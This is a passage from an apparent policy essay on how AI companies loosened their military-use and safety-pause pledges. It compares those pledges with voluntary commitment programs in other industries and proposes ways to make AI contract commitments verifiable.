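When Google removed the pledge in 2025, two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. They also noted that AI had become a general-purpose technology used almost everywhere. This is a reasonable argument for changing the rule, but it doesn't explain why Google needed to drop the weapons ban altogether. The old rule covered only technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, so it might have allowed the classified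 contract Google signed in 2026 for a general-purpose model.

Google entered the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, which would have been harder to reconcile with the old rule, then left after an internal ethics review. If the review was why it left, something like the old rule still influences decisions inside Google. But the public principles no longer include that rule, so outsiders can't hold the company to it.

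OpenAI changed its policy on "military and warfare" without an announcement, and The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI said that it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that the old ban had seemed to rule out work such as cybersecurity projects with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve defenses against drones. The old ban would plainly have covered the partnership, though OpenAI could say that the work protects soldiers from attack.

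In about two years, OpenAI went from forbidding all military use to forbidding a few kinds of it. Anthropic also loosened its restrictions. The Future of Life Institute lists it among the companies that once banned military applications, and Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions during the talks with the Pentagon. The relevant difference is where each firm stopped loosening its restrictions, and an outsider couldn't have predicted that from the earlier changes.

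xAI has sought defense work from the start, so it has no comparable pledge to break. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said of military customers: "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business." Someone who only counted broken promises would rank both companies above Google, although neither has offered the public more protection. A firm's record is useful for judging its promises, but a firm that promises nothing shouldn't get credit for consistency.

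In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, law professor Gilad Abiri (2026) writes that voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient", and he blames institutional design more than bad faith. His example is OpenAI's decision in January 2026 to introduce personalized advertising, after what he describes as two years of insisting that ads were incompatible with trustworthy AI. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the remarks he cites include Altman calling ads "a last resort", which expresses reluctance but isn't a promise. The military policies in the table support his view better.

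Abiri also shows how easily readers can misjudge what a pledge covers. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude, which tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But the company told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", and the document mentions specialized models that it doesn't fully fit. Anthropic disclosed the exception, so it didn't break a promise, but a customer who read only the passage on refusals could still believe that the military's version of Claude had the same instructions.

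### Pledges that depend on rivals

The most important pledges in the companies' safety frameworks are about what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. These pledges would be very hard to keep, because a company that stops releasing models falls behind its competitors.

Under its first framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In a new version dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI added that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

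One sensible argument for such a clause is that if a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, OpenAI may protect few people by withholding a similar one. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival's system was dangerous enough and whether its safeguards were comparable. If several companies adopt the same clause, the least careful developer, even one that never made a pledge, can also lower safety standards at all of them. The condition about staying more protective would limit how far standards fall, but a company can meet it and still be reckless if its rival is more so. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute fear that this conditional approach encourages "a collective race to the bottom".

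Anthropic's pledge was older and stronger. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a sentence saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. A later version promised more directly that Anthropic would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

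The pledge always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward a global catastrophe. From the second version, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later. Anthropic's clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct the widespread impression that its promise was binding.

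Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it moved the most demanding safeguards into the second list. Anthropic gave several reasons:

- Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial left the actual danger unclear.
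- Governments have moved slowly, and the political climate favors competitiveness over safety rules.
- One company may be unable to meet the highest standards alone. The research organization RAND describes the security needed against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's underlying argument was that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company gave Business Insider a similar explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

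Anthropic kept the parts of the policy that had already come due. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and it still promises to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals on which it will grade itself. These additions are useful, but Anthropic calls the goals nonbinding, and outside review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

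This history looks a lot like the shopkeeper's. By its own account, Anthropic met the earlier requirements "at reasonable costs", then rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where those costs might have become prohibitive. An honest company could have done the same after learning that its plan was unworkable, and Anthropic does seem to have discovered the trouble with testing after making the pledge. But it was already clear in 2023 that a pause would help competitors, and the pledge was valuable because it seemed to bind Anthropic anyway.

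Outsiders disagree about the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but became more positive. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. In their view, keeping the promise and later relying on its escape clause would have given the company a reason to play down the danger of its models. They think it is better to admit the constraint openly, although they worry that other companies will copy the retreat without copying the new reports.

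According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind had already effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each said they supported having the option to slow or pause development. Both would slow or pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The two firms had started with different pledges but now had nearly the same one. Neither can be accused of breaking it until all their main rivals agree to stop.

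The current wording may also change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between 2 April and 8 July. Some revisions may be trivial, but a customer who relies on the policy has to reread it about once a month to know what Anthropic is promising.

### Anthropic's two decisions in one week

Anthropic gave up one famous promise in the same week that it accepted severe punishment to keep another. The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, which Amodei refused two days later. A rewrite of that length must have been in preparation well before their meeting, though, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon had anything to do with it.

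On its face, the argument for dropping the pause also applies to the red lines. Anthropic said stopping alone would achieve little because others would carry on. Refusing alone wouldn't keep AI out of mass surveillance either, since xAI had already signed. A company that cared only about the outcome might have signed and tried to influence the Pentagon from inside, just as Anthropic says it must stay at the forefront of AI to influence how the technology develops.

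The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic objects to taking part in certain uses even when others will, as a doctor may refuse to assist at an execution knowing that the prison will find someone else. Developing a powerful model is different because Anthropic considers it dangerous without enough protection, but not wrong in itself.

Anthropic might also argue that it can always refuse a contract, while the highest security standards may be beyond any single company. They may be, but the old policy only required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't meet them, and any company can do that.

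A simpler explanation is that a pause would have put far more at risk than refusing the Pentagon did, especially if Anthropic thought Hegseth was bluffing. A pause would have stopped the new models on which almost all of Anthropic's future revenue depends. A firm that keeps its promises only while the potential loss stays below some limit would have made both decisions.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If Anthropic refused because it objects to taking part in surveillance, it should keep refusing even when that would lose it far more business. If it refused because the loss was small enough to accept, it will keep refusing only until a customer becomes important enough. The evidence so far doesn't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic has not yet had to choose between its red lines and most of its business.

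How much a firm's record on one pledge reveals about another also depends on whether commitment is a general trait. With the invented figures from the start of this section, an outsider who began at even odds, then saw a firm keep one expensive pledge and drop another, would end up 57% confident in the firm. That calculation assumes every pledge tests the same quality. If firms hold some commitments much more firmly than others, the abandoned pause is weak evidence about surveillance, and the outsider should give more weight to the refusal itself.

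OpenAI dropped a general ban on military work, but so did Anthropic, and both may have decided that a total ban was too broad. OpenAI's clause about rivals resembles Anthropic's old footnote. There is no known case of OpenAI accepting a large loss to keep one of its present red lines, but it isn't known to have faced that choice either.

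## What happened to matching pledges in other industries

Very few AI safety pledges have faced a severe test, and the oldest are only a few years old. Other industries have longer records. Groups of clothing brands, internet firms, chemical makers and companies with climate targets have each claimed a common aim but accepted terms of differing strictness, and researchers have measured what some of them did next.

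### Two factory safety programs in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Large cracks had appeared the day before. The bank and shops downstairs stayed shut, but several thousand workers went back into the clothing factories upstairs. Shortly before the collapse, auditors had checked two of those factories against a voluntary industry code.

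Foreign brands promised to make their suppliers' factories safe, but they split into two groups. European companies such as H&M and Primark signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with trade unions. NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* recounts that a mostly North American group, including Walmart and Gap, formed its own program, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Most big US retailers had refused to sign the Accord, objecting to its legally binding provisions and open-ended financial commitment, according to Dollars & Sense's *After Horror, Change?*. As in the Pentagon dispute, both sides professed the same aim but disagreed about who could enforce it.

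In *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility*, Donaghey and Reinecke (2017) compared the two programs using 69 interviews with unions, brands, officials and factory owners, and visits to four factories. The table is based on their account.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 200 brands from 20 countries | 29 brands, all but one North American |
| Who governs | Three brands and three unions, with a UN labor agency in the chair | Brands, outside experts and an independent chair; unions only advise |
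| What a brand owes by law | Fees, steady orders from Bangladesh for two years, obedience to arbitrators | Fees |
| Maximum fee | $500,000 a year | $1 million a year |
| Factories, October 2016 | 1,646 | 770, half of them shared with the Accord |
| When workers may refuse to enter | If they believe the building is unsafe | If there is "an imminent and serious danger" to life |
| If a factory punishes a worker for a safety complaint | Every member must stop buying from it | Each member decides for itself |

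The two programs' inspections were nearly identical. Because many factories supplied brands in both groups, the programs agreed on standards based on Bangladesh's building code, used the same report template and accepted each other's inspections in shared factories. Both published their reports online, whereas ordinary audit reports belonged to the brands that paid for them. By 2014 both had inspected every factory on their lists, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Three years after Rana Plaza*. An outsider who read only the inspection rules would have thought the two commitments were equivalent.

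Either program could cut off a factory that failed to make repairs. By September 2016, the company-run Alliance had suspended 97 factories, about one in eight, while the Accord had dropped 41, or one in forty. A suspension punishes the factory, and the brand only has to buy its shirts somewhere else. The Accord's extra binding terms were aimed at the brands, so suspension rates don't measure whether those terms made it stricter.

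### Repairs and money

The Accord's factories did become safer. When it started, 969 of them had inadequate circuit breakers, which can cause fires. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports that 82.8% of these cases were fully fixed by March 2018. Exits were also a problem, because 97% of the factories had gates on them that someone could lock or pull shut, and 96.5% of factories had dealt with this by then. Locked exits contributed to the deaths of 112 workers in the 2012 Tazreen factory fire, so fixing the exits probably saved lives.

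The Alliance reported that its repairs were 93% complete when it closed at the end of 2018. The Accord had reported roughly 85% that spring. Part of the gap may come from the later date, and part from the suspensions, because a program that drops its worst factories also stops counting them. Suppose 87 out of 100 factories finish 93% of their repairs and the other 13 finish 30%. The average is about 85%. Suspending the 13 raises it to 93% without any more repairs being made.

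Together, the two programs covered about 2,000 of the industry's roughly 5,000 factories in Bangladesh, counting shared factories once. They also didn't cover every hazard. The Accord's inspectors had not been checking boilers before July 2017, when one exploded at Multifabs, a factory on the Accord's list, and killed 13 people.

Many factories couldn't afford the costlier repairs, and NYU Stern's *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017) points out that neither program firmly obliged brands to pay for them. Dollars & Sense, however, interprets the Accord as making brands responsible for ensuring that all repairs were paid for. The clause itself required brands to negotiate terms with their suppliers that made the repairs affordable. That wording falls between the two readings and left much open to dispute.

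The Accord's stronger promise did worse than the Alliance's on severance pay. When a dangerous factory closed for good, the Accord entitled its workers to four months' pay from their employer. Eight factories had closed this way when Donaghey and Reinecke wrote. Workers had received the full amount at one and two or three months' pay at three others, and the amount was still unsettled at the other four. The Alliance paid two months' wages from its own fund, often within days, and left the employer to pay two more, which employers may often never have done. Even some unionists who had signed the Accord preferred the Alliance's speed. Brands can keep a promise to pay from their own fund without anyone's help, but the Accord's promise depended on payment from owners who had just lost their factories.

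The Accord did better at protecting workers who complained. At a Dhaka factory called Dress and Dismatic, managers forced nine workers to resign after union members reported an overloaded floor. The Accord told the factory to rehire them and pay their lost wages if it wanted to keep supplying Accord brands, and the factory complied. At BEO Apparel, which had sacked 48 workers, the owner refused a similar order and closed the factory.

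### The arbitration cases

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI, the two global union federations behind the Bangladesh Accord, took two fashion brands to arbitration in The Hague. According to IndustriALL, they argued in one case that the brand had not made its factories fix hazards in time. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports in *Bangladesh Accord’s binding arbitration process scores legal win* that the arbitrators ruled unanimously that both complaints could proceed to a decision on the merits.

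Both cases settled before that point. One brand settled in December 2017 and made "substantial funds" available for repairs, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* (2017). The other agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories, plus $300,000 to a fund for supply chain workers. The tribunal closed both cases on 17 July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). The unions confirmed in IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) that the brands had met all the terms.

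The $2 million comes to about $13,000 per factory, which would cover little of the work on a building that needs new columns. The settlement also keeps the brand's name secret, so shoppers can't tell which company fell short. Two cases in five years, among more than 200 brands, could mean that most brands complied or that the unions couldn't afford to bring more.

Even so, this is the clearest effect of the binding terms, because nobody could have brought such a case against a member of the Alliance. Campaigners had earlier tried to enforce a voluntary code in a California lawsuit over unpaid overtime. Walmart said that its code of conduct existed to protect the company from reputational harm, and that the workers therefore had no standing to sue. People whose phones turn up in a military search of purchased data are in the same position, since they aren't parties to any AI firm's contract.

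### How much the brands themselves explain

Brands chose which of the two programs to join, so if Accord brands behaved better, the kind of company that signed may explain part of the difference. European companies were more used to bargaining with unions, while American ones worried about lawsuits at home, and Donaghey and Reinecke call Walmart "determinedly anti-union". A brand that already planned to pay for safety would also have found binding terms cheaper to accept.

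About 385 factories belonged to both programs, so their repairs can't be credited to either one alone. Comparing factories that belonged to only one program would be fairer, but the two groups had different customers and probably different buildings.

The programs also influenced each other. Under constant comparison with the Accord, the Alliance published its reports, set up an advisory committee of labor representatives and, nine months in, added a rule against reprisals. Donaghey and Reinecke call this "levelling up". The Alliance's good repair figures therefore come from a voluntary program that ran alongside a binding one. Before 2013, when brands had only voluntary audits, the auditors missed the danger at Rana Plaza. On this evidence, a brand could get its factories repaired without accepting binding terms itself, though this may have depended on a binding program existing.

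### Google, Microsoft and Yahoo in China

Unlike the Bangladesh brands, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all signed the same document, but they still behaved differently. In October 2008 they founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) with human rights groups, academics and investors, after members of Congress had criticized all three over their conduct in China. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information that helped convict the journalist Shi Tao, who received a ten-year sentence. Microsoft had taken down a Chinese blogger's site. Google had run a censored search service, Google.cn, since 2006.

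The GNI's principles committed its members to respect and protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments made demands. Members were to read such demands narrowly, ask for them in writing and be open with users about what they removed. But the principles did not require a company to leave a country that censors, so a member could comply whether it left or stayed.

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to get into the email accounts of human rights activists. It said it would no longer censor its results, and in March it began sending Google.cn's visitors to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. Microsoft kept censoring its Chinese search results, and its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, argued for remaining engaged in the country. Yahoo had handed its Chinese business to Alibaba in 2005 in exchange for a large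 stake, so it had no search service of its own to withdraw. When Yahoo publicly sided with Google over the hacking, Alibaba called the statement "reckless".

Google gave up a service with roughly a third of China's search market. Analysts put its Chinese revenue at a few hundred million dollars a year, or one or two percent of its total, though the lost growth was probably worth much more. Like Anthropic in 2026, it accepted a small certain loss and a larger uncertain one. Microsoft had very little search market share to lose in China, but it also sold software there and needed the government's goodwill. Yahoo gave up nothing in 2010 and went on profiting from its stake in Alibaba.

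Human rights groups praised Google and urged its rivals to follow, while skeptics pointed out that Google trailed the local search engine, Baidu, and might have welcomed an honorable way out. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin accused Microsoft of speaking against human rights simply to contradict Google. In January 2014, after independent assessors had reviewed all three companies, the GNI's board found each of them compliant.

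Later events favored the skeptics, at least on how long the commitment would last. In 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was developing Dragonfly, a censored search app for China. Employees protested, and in 2019 a Google executive told the Senate that the company had ended the project. By then Google had a different chief executive, and China had many more internet users. Google's departure in 2010 was good evidence of what its leaders would do that year, but a much poorer guide to their successors' decisions eight years later.

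### Chemical companies in Responsible Care

A handful of famous companies can't show whether pledges usually work. For that, researchers need many firms, including some that promised nothing.

American chemical makers adopted a program called Responsible Care in 1989, when the industry's reputation was still suffering from a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands. Every member of the main trade association had to join. The program had more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, and each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

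King and Lenox tested the program in their 2000 paper, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using the toxic emissions data that federal law requires factories to report. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' rose by about 2. But when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company over time, the gap in relative performance was no longer statistically significant, and their models explained less than a tenth of the variation in improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully.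 It is therefore safer to conclude that membership didn't speed up the cuts than that it slowed them.

Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half. A member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction as proof that it had kept its pledge. Only a comparison with companies that had made no pledge shows that the pledge added little.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses why self-regulation programs struggle. Poor performers join to benefit from the other members' reputations, members skimp on work that nobody checks, and each company would rather leave it to its rivals to repair the industry's reputation. A lax AI firm has the first of these motives whenever it can use a strict firm's phrases.

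Later research on Responsible Care found more mixed results. Between 1988 and 2001, after allowing for the kind of company that joins, members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But similar methods showed that membership cut accidents by about 3 a year for every 100 plants, or 69%, though another method put the reduction at only 0.66 per 100. A plausible explanation is that companies kept the part of the pledge that was already in their interest, since an explosion damages their own plant, while legal emissions mostly harm the neighbors.

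The association then tightened the program. In 2002 an industry representative responded to the criticism by citing a new management system and a security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed outside certification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King looks back on this research, lists impartial checks among the features successful programs share, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

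Certification made no measurable difference, however. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a proper management system, whereas the engineers in Bangladesh examined the wiring, columns and doors.

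### Climate targets that expired in 2020

Chemical companies had to publish their emissions whether or not they kept their promises, but outsiders often can't find out whether companies met their climate targets. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang traced 1,041 companies with targets for cutting emissions by 2020. They found that 633 had met their targets and 88 (8%) had missed them, but they could find no outcome for the other 320 (31%). The true failure rate is therefore between 8%, if all of those 320 met their targets, and 39%, if all of them missed.

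Finnair, the Finnish airline, was one of the companies whose target disappeared. When 2020 arrived, its financial statements didn't mention the old goal, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), which covered Jiang and her co-authors' study in *Nature Climate Change*. The airline had instead set two new goals, for 2025 and 2045.

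Of the 88 companies that missed their targets, Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78, and only 26 admitted that the target had not been met. None of the 88 issued a press release about it, and the media covered only three of the failures. The researchers found no significant penalty in share prices, trading volumes, shareholder proposals, press sentiment or environmental ratings. Yet new targets attracted wide coverage, and rating agencies treated them as good news. Companies could gain from announcing a target and then miss it without a detectable penalty, which is close to what economists call cheap talk.

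*Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026) reports that, in a Harvard database covering 2000 to 2024, 83% of companies that announced a climate target revised it before the target year. Some of those revisions may have made the target stricter. More reassuringly, *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (Net Zero Tracker, 2026) found that 92% of 4,062 governments and companies had kept the same or a similar target status since the year before. The two figures measure different things, but they conflict less than they seem to, because yearly changes add up. If 8% of targets changed every year, 57% would have changed within ten years.

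Some changes are also hard to spot. Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* describes how the retailer Tractor Supply used the last item of a five-point list to drop all its climate targets. Readers could detect Shell's changes to its interim targets only by comparing reports line by line. The bank UBS delayed one of its targets by ten years.

### Features that went with kept promises

| Program | What bound the company | Who checked | Result |
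|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | A contract that unions could enforce | Engineers, who published reports | Most repairs done |
| Alliance | Fees only | Engineers, who published reports | Most repairs done, beside a binding rival |
| Global Network Initiative | Membership | Assessors, who reported to the board | All three firms passed, whether they left China or stayed |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Membership | The company itself | No faster pollution cuts, but probably fewer accidents |
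| Responsible Care from 2005 | Membership | Outside certifiers | No measurable change |
| Climate targets for 2020 | Nothing | Usually nobody | Between 8% and 39% missed |

The two programs with the best results both sent outside engineers to inspect the hazard itself and published what they found. Both could also penalize a factory by stopping its orders. Public data alone was not enough, since chemical companies' emissions were public throughout. An outside check of a company's procedures was not enough either.

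The effect of binding terms is harder to judge, because only one program had them and its rival did about as well on repairs. They mattered most when a brand itself failed to meet its obligations and the unions wanted money from it. This evidence comes from six programs that each combined several features, so the effects of those features are hard to separate. Both Bangladesh programs also started within months of a disaster that had embarrassed their members worldwide, and another industry could copy the inspections without having the same urgency.

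### What doesn't carry over to classified work

The findings about how companies revise their promises apply fairly well to AI firms, which also rewrite their public policies before they have to meet the difficult commitments, but the findings about enforcement apply poorly.

One reason is how easily outsiders can check a pledge. In March 2010 anybody in Beijing could type a banned phrase into Google and see that the company had stopped censoring. An engineer can return to a factory and check whether a door opens. King and Lenox relied on unusually detailed public records, and warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". No public record shows what a military analyst asked a model to do, so nobody can use the failure rates for climate targets to estimate how often red lines fail on classified networks.

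AI firms also have less bargaining power than the clothing brands had. The brands were customers, and a factory that defied the Accord could lose more than 200 of them at once. An AI firm is a supplier trying to restrain a customer, the Pentagon, that has seven other suppliers. If the firm stops serving the Pentagon, it loses the business and may also face a designation that blacklists it, a risk the brands did not face from garment factories.

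Confidential inspections can still work if someone with power sees the results. American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it keeps its ratings of individual plants confidential. King and Lenox cite research that judged it highly successful, partly because a federal regulator backed it. The institute took its findings to the regulator twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Military AI differs because the customer belongs to the same executive branch that would have to enforce the rules against it, whereas the nuclear regulator did not buy the plants' electricity.

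The Global Network Initiative has already run into this difficulty. Its assessors could examine how Google, Microsoft and Yahoo handled many government demands, but US law barred the companies from telling the assessors about secret national security orders. In October 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member, resigned. It said it could no longer sign statements about the companies' internal practices when the government could forbid them to speak candidly, even to fellow members.

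## How to design a commitment that outsiders can check

The Global Network Initiative's assessors could judge only what the law let companies tell them, and secrecy would limit anyone checking a military AI contract in the same way. Better drafting can solve part of this problem. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and many co-authors, urged AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning claims that people can use evidence to judge as more or less likely to be true. Someone who can see the records could check the claim "Nobody has used our model to search bought location data since March", but not "We oppose mass surveillance". Most public red lines don't meet this standard, even though it is lower than proof in court.

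### Why a firm's silence proves little

Disclosure is the easiest place to start, and in theory firms should do it without being required to. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why in separate papers in 1981, describing a process economists call unraveling. Suppose five AI firms have military contracts, and an expert who read them would score their protections for the public at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. If no firm publishes its contract, outsiders credit each one with the average, 6, so the firms at 10 and 8 gain by publishing. The silent firms now average 4, so the firm at 6 publishes too. That lowers the average to 3, the firm at 4 publishes, and only the worst contract stays hidden.

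The argument requires that publishing is easy, that readers can tell a genuine text from a fake, and that outsiders know the firm is free to publish. Classification and the customer's veto remove that last assurance. Suppose the Pentagon forbids publication half the time, whatever the contract contains, and outsiders can't tell which firms it has silenced. The silent firms now include some with good contracts, and the average across all the silent firms is about 5.1. The firms at 4 and 2 therefore do better by staying silent even when they are free to publish, and outsiders rate the worst contract at more than twice its true value.

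The Pentagon may also want to hide the strictest clauses in particular, because other suppliers would ask for the same concessions if they could read about them. In that case, a firm's silence about its contract could even be a sign that the terms are strict.

OpenAI said that government rules prevented it from publishing the full contract, but it published several clauses the day after the deal. If the February contract had barred analyzing bought data, OpenAI would have had strong reason to publish that clause too, so its absence from the published text is fair evidence that no such clause existed.

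### Publishing part of a classified contract

A supplier could ask for the right to publish every clause that restricts use, along with the definitions those clauses rely on, so that anyone could read what the Pentagon had promised. A list of forbidden uses reveals little about military operations, though an enemy who learns that a weapon must wait for human approval might try to jam the radio link that carries the approval. The supplier would also have to use some of its bargaining power to get the Pentagon to agree.

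Publishing only part of a contract fails if a hidden term undoes a published one. Someone who saw only Google's reported language on surveillance, for example, wouldn't know that Google must also help adjust its filters. The parties can reduce this risk by also publishing a joint statement that no other term narrows the restrictions.

People with security clearances could read the rest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, could examine the whole contract and state publicly whether it permits each of a dozen listed uses. That would inform legislators and anyone else who trusts the GAO. But reviewers need time and access, and outsiders would have little reason to trust their answers if the Pentagon could edit them before publication.

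A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, would let outsiders check whether a released contract matches the one that was signed. A standard program turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that produces the same string. If the Pentagon and OpenAI had both published the fingerprint of their contract on the day they signed it, anyone could have tested the copy that the government later released to Biddle and settled within seconds the dispute over whether it was a draft.

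The parties should add a long random number to the text before they compute the fingerprint. Otherwise an outsider who had guessed most of a clause could test versions with "shall" and "should" to see which matched. The parties should also fingerprint each clause separately, so they can later reveal one and keep the others secret.

All this costs almost nothing. A fingerprint proves that a text has not changed since a certain date, but not that the text is the whole agreement. It is also useless if the government never releases the text.

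### Definitions with listed cases

A published clause can still be too vague to check. The word "intentionally," for example, leaves a loophole in OpenAI's surveillance clause. Tillipman suggests closing it by defining "domestic surveillance" to include foreseeable incidental results, such as Americans' details turning up in a search aimed at someone else. Alternatively, the contract could require set procedures whenever such a result occurs.

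An amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026) is more specific. It names monitoring, identification, tracking, profiling and predictive analytics alongside surveillance. That would help with the Tulsa search, since a list of phones near a street looks like identification even if it isn't "tracking". But the amendment covers these activities only where they "implicate the Fourth Amendment or applicable Federal privacy law", so people could still argue about whether it covers bought data.

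Another approach is to list what a term excludes. One definition in the *HALO Act* (2026), U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill on autonomous weapons, excludes a general class of targets or a type "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft".

Commitments that set a number are even easier to check. According to Axios, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because an operator with less time than that may approve whatever the machine proposes. A time-stamped log would show that an officer who approved forty targets in a minute, spending a second and a half on each, had broken the rule. An officer could still comply by waiting five seconds without thinking.

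When a contract lists specific cases, an engineer, an auditor and a judge can reach the same answer about whether a listed use is allowed. Negotiating the list takes time, and the contract has to state that the cases are only examples, or the Pentagon's lawyers will argue that anything missing from the list is allowed. Lists also go out of date.

### Notice before a change and equal terms for all suppliers

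A firm that can rewrite a red line overnight has promised very little. If it had to publish any change 60 days before it took effect, customers and staff would have time to object or leave. The firm would lose some flexibility, and it would need an exception for emergencies, which it could abuse.

Congress already receives notices about Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but they come too late to prevent the changes or waivers they report. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the research group LawAI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that the Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days after it changes the directive. Under a law passed in December 2025, it must also report each waiver of the directive within 30 days of issuing it. The report must be unclassified and give the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration, though the Pentagon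 may attach a classified annex. The commentary suggests that Congress also require an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, offers a better model. The Pentagon would have to notify the defense committees and wait 30 days before exempting certain weapons that no human continuously monitors, and any one of those committees could object.

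Advance notice doesn't help if the Pentagon can switch to a supplier with looser terms. A supplier could ask for an equal-terms clause, under which the Pentagon holds every supplier of similar models to the same restrictions. This would reassure employees that their firm wasn't giving up work only for a rival to do it. Because the Pentagon would set the terms, the firms wouldn't need to make a legally risky agreement among themselves.

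The drawback is that the Pentagon would bargain harder over each restriction, because a concession to one supplier would become a concession to all eight. Outsiders also couldn't check the promise without comparing the contracts. The simplest solution is for the Pentagon to publish one standard clause and have every contract refer to it. The same December 2025 law is a partial precedent. It tells intelligence agencies to develop model contract terms on matters such as technical data rights, according to *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025), but it doesn't require the agencies to use them.

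### Logs, auditors and staff who report breaches

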